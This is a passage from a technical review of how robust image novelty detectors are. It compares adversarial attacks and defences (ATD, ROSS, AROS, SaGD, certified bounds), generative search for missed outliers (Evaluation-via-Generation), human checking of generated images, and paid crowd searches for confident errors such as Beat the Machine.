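One of the eight outlier sets consists of bird photographs, and CIFAR-10 has a bird class, so those images are familiar under OpenOOD's rule. Even without an attack, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on the Vision Transformer had an AUROC of 0.760 on the birds, compared with at least 0.95 on each of the other seven sets. The bird set lowers the averages somewhat, but one set in eight cannot explain falls as large as those in the table.

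ATD uses an adversarially trained classifier to turn images into features. A generator network produces imitation outlier features, and a discriminator network learns to separate the features of familiar images from those of real and imitation outliers. The discriminator's output is the detection score. Training alters the familiar images and the real outliers, which are photographs of food, but not the imitation features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. The method depends heavily on the robust classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with an ordinarily trained one, the AUROC on hidden outliers fell from 0.862 to 0.147.

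ALOE, ATOM and ATD have no proof of robustness. Each was trained on attacks within a certain limit, and the only evidence that it is robust is that particular attacks failed. For ATD, that evidence is fairly good within 8/255. The attack used to test it ran for 100 steps, and its effect levelled off after about 50. AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks, lowered the AUROC on hidden outliers only from 0.862 to 0.861.

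The choice of outliers mattered more than the length of the attack. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the same defences with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, altering both inliers and outliers. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, ATD's AUROC was 0.371, well below the 0.693 in the table, but under the same attack it was 0.681 on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Mirzaei and Mathis note that ATD's original average included easy sets such as handwritten digits. Testing on outliers that are too easy can therefore lead a team to overestimate a detector's robustness, as well as its ordinary accuracy.

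### ROSS and the cost of adding noise

Adversarial training requires retraining the network, which can take many hours and often requires sample outliers. ROSS, a 2026 method by Stoica and colleagues, works with an existing detector. It makes 25 copies of the input, adds different random noise to each and computes each copy's ordinary novelty score. It then takes the median m of the scores and their median absolute deviation σ, which measures how much they vary. The noise partly disrupts the attacker's finely tuned pattern, and a few extreme scores have little effect on the median.

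The final score also rewards stability, since the designers found that scores usually vary more for outliers than for familiar images. Let t be the value of m that 5% of held-out familiar images exceed. With higher scores meaning more unfamiliar, the ROSS score is

- m, if m is at least t,
- t − (t − m)(1 + λ/σ), if m is below t.

The constant λ is 0.05 in the main experiments, so an image that already looks familiar gets a lower novelty score if its 25 scores agree closely.

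Under ROSS's formula, the stability term lowers scores that are already below t and never moves a score across t. At a threshold of exactly t, ROSS therefore flags the same images as the median alone. The term can change decisions only at a lower threshold, although it can still improve the AUROC.

Stoica and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack to hide outliers from a CIFAR-10 network. They report averages over six outlier sets for the softmax confidence score, alone and with ROSS, including miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

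| Limit on the change | Softmax: AUROC | Softmax: misses | With ROSS: AUROC | With ROSS: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5781 | 92.6% | 0.7765 | 55.9% |
| 4/255 | 0.2506 | 99.3% | 0.6998 | 69.0% |
| 8/255 | 0.0376 | 99.99% | 0.5265 | 89.8% |

At 8/255, the softmax score ranked a hidden outlier as more unfamiliar than a random familiar image in only 3.76% of pairs. ROSS raised this to 52.65%, a large improvement on a ranking that the attack had almost reversed, but barely better than chance. ROSS still missed 89.8% of the outliers, while guessing would miss 95%. It is much more useful at 2/255, where the softmax score alone already failed on more than nine outliers in ten.

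ROSS was also about equally strong against attacks that hid outliers and attacks that raised false alarms. Its AUROC against the second kind was 0.5229 at 8/255. Some older detectors that alter the input before scoring it are less balanced. ODIN shifts each image in the direction that makes it look more familiar, and a method called PRO does the opposite. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and a limit of 4/255, ODIN's AUROC was 0.3136 when the attack hid outliers and 0.2776 when it raised false alarms. (These figures follow the paper's table; its text swaps them.) PRO had the reverse weakness: adding it to one detector, fDBD, lowered the AUROC on hidden outliers from 0.3040 to 0.2838. A defence can therefore protect against false alarms while making misses easier to produce.

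More noise makes ROSS harder to attack up to a point, but it also makes ordinary outliers harder to detect. Stoica and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with GEN, a score that uses the entropy of the classifier's probabilities.

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers hidden at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.9115 | 0.1894 |
| 0.05 | 0.8955 | 0.4385 |
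| 0.1 | 0.8472 | 0.5432 |
| 0.25 | 0.5884 | 0.5046 |

At the lowest noise level, 0.025, the detector works well on ordinary outliers, but its performance collapses under attack. At the highest level, attacks make little difference because the detector already misses 82.1% of unaltered outliers, compared with 32.2% at the lowest level. The designers chose 0.1 for their main tests and describe the loss of performance on clean data as minimal. That seems to understate it, since the detector misses 45.8% of unaltered outliers at 0.1, over 13 points more than at 0.025.

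### Did the attacks on ROSS take the defence into account?

An adaptive attack targets the complete detector, including any added defence. The main tests of ROSS instead computed gradients for only the base score, such as the softmax confidence, and then checked how ROSS handled the resulting images. An attacker who knows about the noise could do better by looking for a single change that works on most of the noisy copies. The standard method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many random copies before each step.

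Stoica and colleagues report in an appendix that EOT was weaker than the ordinary attack. ROSS's AUROC was about 3 points higher under EOT, and its miss rate was about 7 points lower. They argue that this is unsurprising, citing earlier research in which EOT helped only when the noise was much stronger, with a standard deviation of 0.5 or more. They think the average over random copies guides the attack unreliably, whereas the gradient of the base score gives a precise direction.

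The explanation is plausible, but the test used a limit of 4/255 and five noisy copies, whereas the 52.65% figure comes from a limit of 8/255 and 25 copies. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong. An adaptive test that produces a weaker result has therefore not found the best attack, and it adds no support for the original figure. Attacks without gradients could not reliably defeat ROSS within 8/255 either, but they usually have less information. It is safest to assume that ROSS detects hidden outliers at no better than the reported rate, and possibly worse.

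### Certified bounds

Another way to defend against PGD is to prove that no attack can succeed. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein proposed the Guaranteed OOD Detector to do this in 2020, and they later proposed ProoD. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, both methods use something similar to interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest values each part of the network could take for any allowed change to the image.

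Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − 3b, and the attacker can set a anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The smallest possible result is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and the calculation repeats up to the final layer. If the resulting upper limit on the classifier's confidence is low enough, the novelty score exceeds the threshold for every image in the allowed set. No search within ε could then find a miss, so an attack on that outlier is unnecessary.

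Of these replies, only this one gives a guarantee for a specific image and a specified amount of change. The guarantee covers only changes within ε to outliers for which someone has computed the bound, so the detector may still accept other outliers without any alteration. The bounds also become loose as they pass through many layers, because the method allows for combinations of values that no real image would produce. Failing to certify an outlier therefore doesn't prove that a change within ε would make the detector accept it.

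Loose bounds limit how large ε can be in certified methods. Azizmalayeri and colleagues judge that these methods cannot yet compete with adversarially trained ones at ε = 8/255. A team therefore has to choose between a proof that covers small changes and better measured performance on larger changes without a proof.

### AROS and its stability theorem

AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis's method, uses ideas from control theory. An adversarially trained network turns the image into features z, which then evolve according to dz/dt = h(z), where h is a learned function. The features stop changing at an equilibrium, where h(z) = 0. If the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, features that start close enough to it return to it. The aim is for a small adversarial change to die away before the detector decides.

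In one dimension, suppose dz/dt = −2(z − z*), where z* is the equilibrium. After time t, a deviation from z* is multiplied by e^(−2t). AROS lets the features evolve for 5 units of time, which would reduce a deviation of 1 to about 0.00005. With −0.1 in place of −2, the equilibrium is still stable, but the deviation would only shrink to about 0.61.

In many dimensions, the corresponding condition is that all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of h at the equilibrium have negative real parts. AROS trains for this indirectly, with penalties that push each diagonal entry of the matrix to be negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined. Any matrix of that form meets the condition. To imitate outliers, AROS fits a bell curve to the features of each familiar class and samples unlikely points from it. A final layer keeps the familiar and outlier equilibria far apart.

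The evidence that AROS withstands pixel changes of 8/255 is experimental, because the theorem behind the method doesn't provide a certified bound. It guarantees that sufficiently small deviations in the features die away, but doesn't specify how small they must be. A change of 8/255 in the pixels might move the features a long way, possibly into the region that leads to the wrong equilibrium. And the penalties encourage the stability condition on the training data, but don't ensure that it holds for a new image.

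AROS has the strongest evidence of any defence discussed here. In the CIFAR-100 test on which ATD's AUROC fell to 0.371, AROS's fell from 0.882 without an attack to 0.801 with one, and to 0.764 under a stronger attack, Adaptive AutoAttack. At a 5% false alarm rate, AROS's miss rate was already high at 39.3% and rose fairly little under attack, to 45.2%. The stability penalties seem essential, because the AUROC under attack was 0.176 when ordinary training replaced them. It was 0.567 without the adversarially trained network at the start.

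A layer that damps small changes might also shrink the gradients that an attacker needs. PGD could then fail even though the detector would miss other inputs nearby, a problem called gradient masking. One check is to create the altered images on a different network and see whether they fool the detector more easily than a direct attack does. Three such transferred attacks on AROS were weaker than direct PGD. At a limit of 16/255, they left an AUROC of at least 0.823 on the CIFAR-100 outliers, while direct PGD lowered it to 0.703. The gradients of AROS were evidently still useful to the attacker, although a stronger direct attack might exist.

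### The sharpness-aware defence of 2025

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that adversarial training is weak partly because altered images make the loss change abruptly when the network's weights change slightly, so training tends to settle on poor features. Their method, SaGD, looks for weights where the loss stays low despite small changes to them. At each update it moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there and uses that gradient to improve the original weights. It represents images in two curved spaces and uses a nearest-neighbour novelty score. Unlike ATD and ATOM, it needs no sample outliers.

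On CIFAR-10, SaGD averaged an AUROC of 0.948 and a miss rate of 27.7% at a 5% false alarm rate, over clean images and five attacks at 8/255. ATD averaged 0.874 and 42.6% in the same test. SaGD would be clearly ahead of every other defence if these attacks were as strong as those used on AROS.

The five attacks in the SaGD paper were probably weaker than those used by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. They come from TorchAttacks, a software package for attacking classifiers, and the description of the set-up does not mention targeting the novelty score. The results for ATOM also suggest that the attacks were weaker. In the SaGD paper, ATOM kept an AUROC of 0.726 under a ten-step PGD attack. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATOM's score directly with 100 steps, its AUROC was 0.447 when they altered outliers to hide them, 0.156 when they altered normal inputs to raise false alarms, and 0.067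 when they did both. The two papers used different outlier sets, but that is hardly enough to explain such large gaps.

SaGD offers no certified bound. It flattens the loss with respect to the network's weights, but an attacker changes the pixels, and stability under one kind of change does not imply stability under the other. Its protection also depends on the attack used in training. SaGD trains on images from an attack called Jitter. When the researchers trained on PGD images instead, the network resisted one type of attack well but seemed to generalise poorly to others. Until someone uses PGD to attack SaGD's nearest-neighbour score, its figures are best read as evidence about attacks on the classifier.

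### Whether a detector needs to resist these attacks

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing and want every new detector to pass through at least the first. A designer would start with strong attacks such as PGD, then use larger networks and realistic datasets such as ImageNet, then develop a strategy against attacks, and finally test against adaptive attacks and outliers altered to look familiar. They include adaptive attacks for completeness, but do not regard resistance to them as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set a higher standard, because they think a detector meant for safety should recognise an outlier even after an adversary has altered it.

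Who is right depends on whether anyone has a reason to alter the inputs. A fraud detector or a filter for banned images faces people who want to get past it. The specification given earlier for the traffic-sign system excludes editing pixels after the camera has taken the image, so PGD would be searching outside the search space. A hidden outlier proves that the detector accepts some image within a few colour levels of one that it flags, but not that a camera would ever record that image. An attacker's success rate of 99.99% does not measure how often misses occur in ordinary use.

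Resistance to PGD might still matter without an attacker if it also made detectors more reliable under ordinary disturbances. Mirzaei and Mathis added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and to CIFAR-100 outliers. The AUROC of all eight detectors they compared with AROS fell to between 0.54 and 0.61, including one that had separated the clean images perfectly. Resistance to PGD varied greatly among these eight but made little difference to how well they handled noise. ALOE had resisted PGD better than ATOM, with an AUROC of 0.161 against 0.016, but did slightly worse under noise, with 0.545 against 0.573. ATD had resisted PGD far better than either but reached only 0.592 under noise. AROS did well on both, with 0.843 under noise.

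Results from nine detectors on one pair of datasets are limited evidence, but they do not support using an attack score in place of tests with ordinary disturbances. Gradient attacks can quickly show that a detector misses inputs close to a known outlier. To find misses that could occur without an attacker, a search has to change what the image shows while keeping it realistic.

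## Generating realistic outliers that the detector accepts

A generative model turns a short list of values into a picture. A searcher can adjust these values to change the digits, colours and background in a picture of a house number while it still looks like a photograph. The searcher keeps adjusting them until the detector accepts the picture. In 2022, Yoon and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, Evaluation-via-Generation (EvG), as a more realistic test than adding faint noise.

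### How Evaluation-via-Generation works

EvG starts by defining a search space. A generator g maps a list of numbers z, called the latent code, to an image x = g(z). The variation model is the set of all images that g can produce. Yoon and colleagues built three:

- The affine model takes a real outlier and rotates, shifts, scales and shears it. Its code has five numbers, with limits such as 45 degrees of rotation either way.
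- The colour model changes a real outlier's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so its code has four numbers.
- The GAN model creates new images with StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. Its code is a point on a sphere in 64 dimensions. Yoon and colleagues trained one StyleGAN2 on house numbers (the SVHN collection) and another on faces of celebrities (CelebA).

The searcher wants the code whose image has the lowest novelty score, s(g(z)). EvG expresses this goal as a probability distribution over codes, the adversarial distribution:

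p(z) is proportional to exp(−s(g(z))/T).

Codes that produce familiar-looking images get a high probability. The temperature T controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on them, and as T approaches zero, it all goes to the codes with the lowest score. Yoon and colleagues rescaled each detector's scores so that the scores of familiar images had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then set T = 1. A code whose score is one standard deviation lower than another's is therefore e (about 2.7) times as probable.

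They drew samples from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC):

1. Start at a random code and compute the score of its image.
2. Propose a nearby code by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. If the new score is lower, move there. If it is higher by d, move there with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise stay.
4. Repeat for 2,000 steps and keep the lowest-scoring image seen along the way.

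(The paper's appendix prints the formula for step 3 with its sign reversed, which would send the search towards higher scores.)

A local optimiser accepts only improvements, so it stops at the bottom of the first valley it enters. Suppose the lowest score is 1 in one valley and −2 in another, and the ridge between them reaches 2. A local optimiser that starts in the shallower valley ends at 1. The Markov chain accepts a rise of 1 with probability exp(−1), about 37%, so it can cross the ridge and find the deeper valley. Yoon and colleagues also tried coordinate descent, which adjusts one number at a time, and it got stuck where the Markov chain did not.

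A chain that runs long enough will visit every minimum, but 2,000 steps may not be enough. As with PGD, the measured AUROC is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC.

EvG needs only the detector's novelty scores, but with 5,000 chains of 2,000 steps, it computes 10 million of them for each detector and variation model. That is a thousand times as many as the traffic-sign specification allows. At the speeds Yoon and colleagues measured, computing them on one graphics processor would take about half an hour for a simple confidence score and about three days for CSI, the slowest detector.

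### Detectors that tied on house numbers

Yoon and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and tested detectors that already distinguished it well from images of house numbers. The table shows the AUROC of four of these detectors. SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, CSI combines several novelty scores computed from features learned without labels, and ATOM is the adversarially trained detector from the previous section.

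| Detector | Clean set | Small perturbations | Affine search | Colour search | GAN search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

The four detectors' scores on the clean set are within 0.005 of each other, so a team would have little reason to prefer one. Under GAN search, the scores range from 0.169 to 0.893. The Mahalanobis distance had an unfair advantage on the clean set because its implementation used 1,000 house numbers to set its weights, which makes its collapse on generated house numbers more striking.

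Which detector looks best depends on the search space. ATOM is far ahead under small perturbations, and CSI is far ahead under GAN search. When the generator produces faces, ATOM leads again, with an AUROC of 0.771 against CSI's 0.484. CSI was also weaker on real faces, at 0.890, so a second fixed set would have revealed part of this problem without any search.

ATOM's score of 0.992 also depends on the attack. Yoon and colleagues limited the perturbations to 0.01, or about 2.6 colour levels, and used no gradients. The gradient attacks described earlier, which used larger perturbations, pushed ATOM's score below chance.

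Resistance to small perturbations did not protect detectors against larger, more natural changes. The Guaranteed OOD Detector's AUROC on house numbers was 0.943 for clean images and 0.714 under small perturbations, but rotating, shifting and stretching the images lowered it to 0.565. CSI did well under the affine and colour searches, probably because its training uses similar transformations.

### MinRank and the worst image found

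An AUROC averages over thousands of searches. For the GAN model, Yoon and colleagues also report MinRank, which describes only the worst outlier, the one with the lowest score. MinRank is the number of familiar test images, out of 10,000, that score lower than this outlier. A MinRank of 0 means that the detector rated the outlier as more familiar than every familiar image. An ideal detector would have a MinRank of 10,000.

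Under GAN search with house numbers, MinRank was 0 for SNGP, 2 for the Mahalanobis distance, 1,522 for ATOM and 6,866 for CSI. To flag the worst image found, a team using ATOM would also have to flag about 85% of familiar images, and a team using CSI about 31%.

MinRank can be low without any search. At a 5% false alarm rate, every outlier ranked below 9,500 is a miss. The highest MinRank for any detector on the real house numbers or faces was 8,208, so every detector missed at least one ordinary test image. A low MinRank shows that a bad miss exists, but not how common such images are.

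The images are often more useful to a developer than either figure. The Mahalanobis distance accepted pictures tinted pink or cyan with high confidence. SSD, which scores distance in features learned without labels, repeatedly accepted photographs of white women with blonde hair. A developer who notices such a pattern can look for more examples and then try to fix the problem.

Detectors share some of these blind spots. Yoon and colleagues collected the worst images for each detector and tested the other detectors on them. The images fooled detectors of a similar design more easily, while CSI and Outlier Exposure (OE), which trains a classifier to have low confidence on sample outliers, each detected the other's worst cases. Running both would therefore catch outliers that fool only one, though a search aimed at the pair might still find images that fool both.

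These results date from 2022 and cover small images and detectors that are now several years old. The datasets are still in use. *DUO* (2026), a paper on detection with diffusion models, includes CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. Yoon and colleagues suspected that Vision Transformers would also be vulnerable and planned to add them, but left them out of the paper.

### A later test of ATOM and Outlier Exposure

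Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, tested ATOM and OE again with a different search. They trained one StyleGAN on photographs of faces and another on cartoon faces, then searched for latent codes whose images a classifier would assign to a chosen class, such as "airplane". An attempt succeeded only if the detector also accepted the image at a 5% false alarm rate. This test is stricter than searching for any outlier the detector misses, because a face that the detector accepts but the classifier assigns to a different class counts as a failure.

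The search used gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps when gradients were available. When only the classifier's outputs were available, it used Powell's method, which searches along one direction at a time, for up to 25,000 queries. The table gives results for one type of network (WideResNet) and the generator that produces realistic faces.

| Detector and familiar data | Misses on fixed outliers | Success with gradients | Success without gradients |
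|---|---|---|---|
| OE, CIFAR-10 | 0.110% | 44% | 35% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 0.014% | 86% | 23% |
| OE, traffic signs | 0.002% | 73.3% | 7.4% |
| ATOM, traffic signs | 0.016% | 59.3% | 0.9% |

The search found faces that both detectors accept and that the classifier then labels as a particular traffic sign, although the fixed test would suggest that these detectors almost never fail. Which sign the classifier outputs matters for a harm criterion like the one in the traffic-sign specification, because a false speed limit is much worse than a false parking sign.

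The success rates measure the share of search attempts that produced an outlier the detector accepted. They do not estimate how often the detector would miss outliers in use, because an optimiser chose the inputs, including faces that a car's camera would not be expected to encounter. The rates are also based on only ten attempts per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10 and 430 for traffic signs.

Some of the yields understate even what the search could achieve. Against OE on CIFAR-10, the search with the cartoon generator succeeded in 13% of attempts with gradients and 63% without. Since gradients only add information, the optimiser was evidently getting stuck. When Hu and Pang replaced the optimiser with Adam, success with real-looking faces rose from 27% to 49% against OE (under one choice of loss function) and from 86% to 99% against ATOM.

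### Generating one test set for every detector

EvG has to run again for each detector. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead generate a fixed set of images from the training data and give it to every detector. Their "near" outliers look similar to the training images but belong to none of the training classes. Their "shifted" images look different but keep their original class, so they count as familiar under OpenOOD's rule. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore use the shifted images to test whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

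One method makes near outliers by adding two terms to the generator's usual training loss. The first penalises visual difference from training images, measured by comparing image features computed by a separate network. The second rewards differences between the predictions of several classifiers, on the assumption that their predictions will match for familiar classes.

Mukhoti and colleagues measure disagreement between classifiers as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose one classifier is certain an image shows a cat and another is certain it shows a dog. Their average prediction is 50% for each animal, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each individual prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both classifiers give 50% to each animal, the two terms cancel and the disagreement is 0, even though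 both are unsure. For CIFAR-10, they kept images with a disagreement between 0.2 and 0.6, because images below that range were probably familiar and images above it were probably too strange to be a hard test.

The generated outliers were harder to detect than most collected ones. With ImageNet as the familiar data, a group of five large Vision Transformers had an AUROC of 0.958 on ImageNet-O, 0.986 on OpenImage-O and 0.992 on Textures, but only 0.886 on the generated set. Species was harder still, at 0.773, though more than half of the Species images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked contained a familiar object. The paper says that every collection except Species was easier than the generated set for every detector, but in its own results ImageNet-O was slightly harder for five of the twelve combinations of an older convolutional network with a detector.

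Mukhoti and colleagues also found that detectors ranked in broadly the same order on the generated set as on the collected sets. They conclude that a team might not need a separate outlier set. This would help when the training data are unusual and have no established benchmark.

The conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict EvG, where the ranking of detectors changed with the search space, because the two methods measure different things. Mukhoti and colleagues give all detectors the same images, while EvG searches for each detector's weakest point. Mukhoti and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument assumes the collected sets predict performance in real use. If the collected sets all lack the same kind of outlier, a generated set that reproduces their ranking could lack it too.

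Researchers have also responded to detectors that tie near the top by building harder fixed test sets. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) built three in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* because scores on the usual benchmarks had saturated. They tested detectors based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and none was consistently best. As with EvG, a tie disappeared once the test became harder, but fixed sets cannot adapt to a particular detector.

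### Diffusion models make outliers mainly for training

Diffusion models start with random noise and gradually remove it until an image appears. They can generate a much wider range of images than a GAN trained on house numbers, and can be guided by text prompts. Much recent work uses them to give detectors more outliers to train on, rather than to find outliers that detectors miss.

*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the Guaranteed OOD Detector, prompts Stable Diffusion for a picture of a familiar class, such as a hen. At each denoising step, it also pushes the image in the direction that raises its novelty score. The score is based on the classifier's outputs in one version and on nearest-neighbour distance in the other. The result is often a hen with a distorted comb, feathers or claws. *GOOD* then trains the classifier to separate these pictures from familiar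 ones.

Training on the generated images lowered the average miss rate over four outlier sets from 48.7% to 30.8%, at a 5% false alarm rate and with a 100-class version of ImageNet as the familiar data. The main reported result, a 17.7% miss rate, also required a new score that combines the two earlier scores. Their weighting comes from comparing the whole test set with familiar images, so a detector that must judge each input as it arrives could not use this weighting unchanged.

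GOOD raises the novelty score, so it moves towards images that the detector flags more strongly. A search for misses would have to lower the score, but that alone would not be enough. With a prompt for a hen, the search would probably produce an ordinary hen, which the detector should accept. The searcher would need to prompt for an outlier and keep the image an outlier throughout the search.

Vision-language models could help choose which outliers to generate. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to name everything in a picture except its main object, then a diffusion model to generate outliers close to the familiar data. The method again uses the generated images for training, but the same steps could produce candidate test inputs.

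*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) describes an approach closer to testing. It uses a diffusion model to add unfamiliar objects to real scenes by redrawing part of each image, to extend datasets for finding such objects. Earlier datasets contained objects cut from other photographs and pasted in, which looked less realistic. A team testing the traffic-sign system could use inpainting to add a bakery's sign to a photograph of a real street, leaving the rest unchanged, then vary the sign's shape and colour using the detector's scores as a guide.

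### When a generated outlier is not a miss

A generator may produce a familiar object by accident, in which case the detector is right to accept it. This risk is small when a GAN was trained only on house numbers and the familiar classes are animals and vehicles, but much larger for a diffusion model that can generate anything. *Bad-OOD*, another method for making training outliers, is based on the observation that synthetic outliers often fall too close to the familiar data or so far away that they look unrealistic.

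As with the collected outlier sets, a search concentrates these mistakes, especially when the detector is good. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 generated images show a familiar class and the detector accepts 95 of them. If it also accepts 20% of the 9,900 true outliers, there are 1,980 real misses, and fewer than 5% of the accepted images are mistakes by the generator. If a better detector accepts only 0.5% of the true outliers, there are about 50 real misses, and two thirds of the accepted images are mistakes by the generator. Software testers have seen a similar effect with classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a human assessment by Riccio and Tonella in which generated inputs that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was high quality.

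The image may also be an artefact that shows nothing. Yoon and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 sometimes produced noise during their search, though not during ordinary generation, because the search had reached codes that do not correspond to realistic pictures. They could not prevent this, and they kept the noise images because noise is still outside the familiar distribution. These images are therefore true misses, but they weaken the claim that the GAN column in the results measures realistic variation.

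Mukhoti and colleagues' near outliers for ImageNet are mostly unrecognisable patchworks, made of pieces of a familiar class in the wrong order. They argue that an outlier need not show a real object as long as it has the desired properties. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a camera would hardly ever record such an image. Some of these images may also not be outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed a photograph if a familiar object was even partly visible, and a patchwork of a hen might fail that test. Mukhoti and colleagues used a second group of classifiers to check that their outliers had lost their original class, but this does not settle the question, because classifiers can also misread a difficult picture of a familiar object.

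Human checking can remove both familiar objects and artefacts. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) shows how to do this for classifiers on a fairly large scale. In that study, 364 people judged generated images that had caused errors. Two people assessed whether each image was valid, meaning that it showed one of the task's classes, and whether it still had its intended label. The study checked the quality of their answers and counted the images on which both agreed.

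For a novelty detector, the first question must be reversed, because a valid outlier shows none of the familiar classes. If the specification requires realism, the outlier must also look like something a camera could record. The rules for disputed labels in the traffic-sign specification would work here too. Listing the classifier's most likely labels beside each image, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did, would help the assessors notice familiar objects.

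Automated validators are a poor substitute here. According to *Benchmarking Generative AI Models*, the usual ones check only whether an input comes from the same distribution as their training data. That makes them novelty detectors too, so they may miss the same inputs as the detector under test.

Human checks can be fairly inexpensive. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate altered images, paid participants £9 an hour for about 18 minutes of work, or £2.70 each. Checking all 10 million images in an EvG search would be too expensive at that rate, but people only need to see the final image from each chain. If many of those are invalid, the team should change the generator or its limits and search again, because chains that ended at noise may have passed over real misses.

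### What a generator cannot draw

Human checks cannot add kinds of outlier that the generator never produces. A StyleGAN2 model trained on photographs of house numbers can recombine their digits, colours and backgrounds, but it won't produce a bakery sign. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that EvG still depends on someone choosing the outlier collection.

Diffusion models have a wider range, but their training data limit them too. Gao and colleagues found that every image-generating method did poorly on Textures. They attribute this to Stable Diffusion's difficulty drawing images with similar features. *BOOD* (2025) warns of weaker results when a dataset differs greatly from the diffusion model's training data. *RODEO* (2025) tried DreamBooth, a method for changing details in images, on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The results were poor, although the method worked well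 on natural photographs and faces. A team working with X-rays or radar images could face the same problem.

An image generator's gaps are likely to include rare things, which a novelty detector most needs to catch. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for simple concepts that text-to-image models draw incorrectly. They found more than 247,000 groups of failures in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that Gao and colleagues used, and linked them to a lack of training examples. If a searcher asks such a model for an unusual road vehicle and gets an ordinary lorry, the detector hasn't been tested on the unusual vehicle. That test requires a real photograph, which someone may have to find or make.

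## Paying people to find confident errors

People can guess what a model might have missed and test the guess without gradients or a generator. A person who needs a picture of an unusual road vehicle, for example, can photograph one or look for one online. The best-known scheme for paying people to make and test such guesses is Beat the Machine, which Josh Attenberg, Panagiotis Ipeirotis and Foster Provost developed with support from AdSafe Media, a company that kept ads off objectionable web pages.

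Beat the Machine pays people to find a classifier's confident errors. A novelty detector is certain to miss these only when the inputs are outliers and its novelty score is based on the classifier's confidence. A team with another kind of detector would have to pay people to find outliers that the detector accepts.

### Why reading random pages takes too long

AdSafe needed to recognise pages with hate speech so that advertisers could avoid them. If a classifier labels a hateful page as harmless, usually nobody tells the company. Credit card companies do find out about fraud they missed, because the customer eventually complains.

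In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost calculate how long it would take to find such a page by reading at random. Suppose 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier gets 5% of each class wrong. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its arithmetic works only with 95% accuracy.) Then one page in 20,000 is hateful and missed (0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005). Someone who read 20,000 random pages to find it would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged. Unusual kinds of hate speech, such as the hatred of dwarves and of data miners that Attenberg and colleagues had come across, would take longer still to find.

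The cost depends on who reads the pages. Ipeirotis (2011) reported in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* that a student intern could check about 200 websites an hour for adult content at $15 an hour. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, checked 2,500 an hour for $12. At these rates, finding one missed hateful page would cost $1,500 with interns or $96 with online workers, not counting the cost of second opinions.

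The usual shortcut for finding a classifier's errors is to check the cases where it is least certain. This is quick, but most of the errors it finds are known unknowns, and it misses the cases where the classifier is confidently wrong.

Ipeirotis and his collaborators had also tried asking workers to find examples of a rare kind of page. Eventually, new submissions resembled earlier ones and the classifier stopped improving. It still did very well in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the collected data for testing, because the held-back pages were of the same few kinds. But it failed on kinds that nobody had submitted. Workers had no reason to look for anything new, so the researchers next paid them for pages that the classifier got wrong.

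### Four versions of Beat the Machine

In the first version, players recruited on Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus a flat bonus for each error, with a maximum of 50 cents. Separate, trusted judges labelled each page, and the system compared their label with the classifier's. To make cheating harder, the researchers recruited these judges on another platform, oDesk, and used student interns as judges in the experiments. The judges took between a few minutes and a few hours, so players did not know whether they were playing well.

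The second version classified each page immediately and asked the player whether the answer was correct. A player who submitted the page received provisional points, which turned into cash once the judges confirmed the error. This removed the delay, but players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were much easier to find. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and always saying that the classifier was wrong.

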